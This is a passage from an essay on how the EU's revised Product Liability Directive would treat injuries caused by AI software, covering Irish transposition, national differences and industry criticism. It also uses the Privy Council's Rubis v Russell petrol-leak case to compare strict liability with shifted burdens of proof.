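In May 2026 Ireland was drafting secondary legislation (rules that a minister makes under existing powers). The government had indicated that it would meet the deadline, according to *EU revised Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing for insurers by the law firm A&L Goodbody. No finished Irish measure had been reported by early December. In September *Irish civil servants criticised in private missive for delays* (2026), in The Irish Times, reported that John Callinan, who heads the prime minister's department, had told senior colleagues there was no excuse for missing EU deadlines. He was writing about EU legislation in general.

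The Commission may send a country that misses the deadline a letter of formal notice, the first step towards a case in the EU's Court of Justice. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reported that the Commission sent such letters over several other directives in September 2026 and gave governments two months to respond.

A delay would matter to someone like Foley, because people generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. An Irish judge would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and Foley might be able to sue the State for losses the delay caused. The existing law, the Liability for Defective Products Act 1991, makes producers liable without fault but contains nothing like the new rules on disclosure and presumptions. Foley would also have to argue that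 the Act covers software. Arthur Cox's *Evolving Product Liability and Safety Landscape*, another law firm's briefing, describes the old definition of a product as covering purely tangible items.

National versions of the directive may also differ. Finland and Sweden removed the word "excessive" from their drafts, so a claimant there would only need to show that she faced difficulties. This could make the last presumption much easier to obtain, but it may not survive a challenge, because Article 3 forbids member states from being stricter or more lenient than the directive unless the directive says otherwise. Finland also plans to keep excluding the development risk defence, which the directive allows, so a developer could not use it against Foley there even if it could in Germany.

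The directive preserves national claims based on something other than a product's defectiveness, and its recitals give fault as an example. Even so, Faegre Drinker reported that it was unsettled in Germany whether claimants could also sue for negligence. In Ireland, Foley should be able to add a negligence claim, which might help if she could not prove a defect but had evidence that the developer gave users poor support.

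### What industry objects to

Businesses complain most about the directive's vague language. The European Justice Forum, a Brussels organisation that represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions in Article 10. At a March 2026 meeting in Brussels, business leaders and lawyers warned that inconsistent national laws could divide the EU's single market and increase litigation.

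The criticism of the wording is fair. Nobody yet knows what courts will count as "likely" or as "excessive" difficulty, so developers cannot easily insure against liability under these terms. But a precise threshold would be hard to write for products as different as pacemakers and chatbots, and courts already apply vague standards such as reasonable care. The directive also requires member states to publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the Commission to collect them in a public database. This should make the law clearer over time, although the first defendants will have to pay for the litigation that clarifies it.

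Another concern is that litigation will increase. The Irish lawyer Duncan Grehan, in *Producer pays*, expects more group claims and more outside investors paying for lawsuits. Such funding could encourage weak claims, but it could also pay for the experts that an individual like Foley cannot afford. The directive limits weak claims by requiring a claimant to present a plausible case before disclosure, and to show that a defect or causal link is likely before she can use the last presumption.

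A claimant who establishes none of the presumptions must still prove everything, so Grehan overstates the change in describing the new rules as placing the burden of proof heavily on producers. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, had wanted a full reversal of the burden. But once a presumption applies, the effect on a developer may be much the same as a full reversal, especially if its own engineers cannot explain the output.

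The trade-secret objection is weaker because courts can restrict who sees the evidence, as they have in the copyright cases against OpenAI. A secret could still leak, which is a reason to choose the expert and the conditions of access carefully.

### Strict liability and a petrol leak in Nassau

A legislature could go further and impose liability regardless of precautions or defects. Courts in some common-law countries already do this for dangerous things that escape from land, under a rule from the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*. Lord Leggatt (2026), in *Rubis Bahamas Ltd v Lillian Antoinette Russell*, explained why a victim's ignorance supports such a rule.

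In late 2012 a pipe at a petrol station in Nassau began to leak, and about 24,000 gallons escaped before anyone repaired it. Lillian Russell, who owned property across the road, sued Rubis, the company that leased the station to its operator and supplied the fuel. She failed to prove that Rubis had been negligent, but the Bahamian courts held it liable under *Rylands*. Rubis appealed to the Privy Council, arguing that petrol stations are an ordinary use of land.

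The Privy Council rejected this argument in March 2026. Leggatt reasoned that storing large amounts of petrol is a specialised and exceptionally dangerous activity, even if petrol stations are common. He added at paragraph 121 that the companies carrying out such activities are typically large, while their victims are often people of modest means. He said the victims have "no means of knowing, when considering whether to bring a claim", what precautions the company took or how those compared with the industry's usual practice.

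His remark concerns the decision to sue, where strict liability has an advantage over a shifted burden of proof. A developer that bears the burden may still win at trial by producing evidence of good testing that the claimant has never seen. She has to risk the legal costs before she knows how good that evidence is. Under strict liability, the developer's precautions do not affect whether it is liable, so she does not need to guess how well it tested.

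The Product Liability Directive gives her only part of this advantage. She can ignore the developer's precautions, but she may still have to guess whether its records will show that the product was as safe as people could expect. That is usually easy to judge for a badly made bottle, but if an AI model makes occasional mistakes by design, the parties may argue about much the same tests as in a negligence case.

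The objection to full strict liability is that a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for the same injury. In the case of petrol, Leggatt answered that whoever creates an exceptional danger for their own purposes should bear the cost when it causes harm. That reasoning could fit an AI system that controls dangerous machinery, but it fits a homework chatbot poorly. A court would also find it difficult to extend *Rylands* to software, since the rule concerns things that escape from land, and Leggatt accepted that it may be desirable to leave further expansion to legislatures.

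Russell's case also shows how much a claimant must still prove under strict liability. A leak in 1994 had already damaged her land. An independent investigation mapped the petrol from the 2012 leak and did not find that it had reached her property, and samples from both sides' experts contained only traces of fuel. The trial judge had awarded her $692,825 and the Bahamian appeal court had reduced this to $159,450, but neither court had examined the evidence on whether the 2012 leak caused any damage. The Privy Council sent the case back for a decision on that question. Leggatt advised both sides to settle, because their legal costs must already have far exceeded anything she could realistically win.
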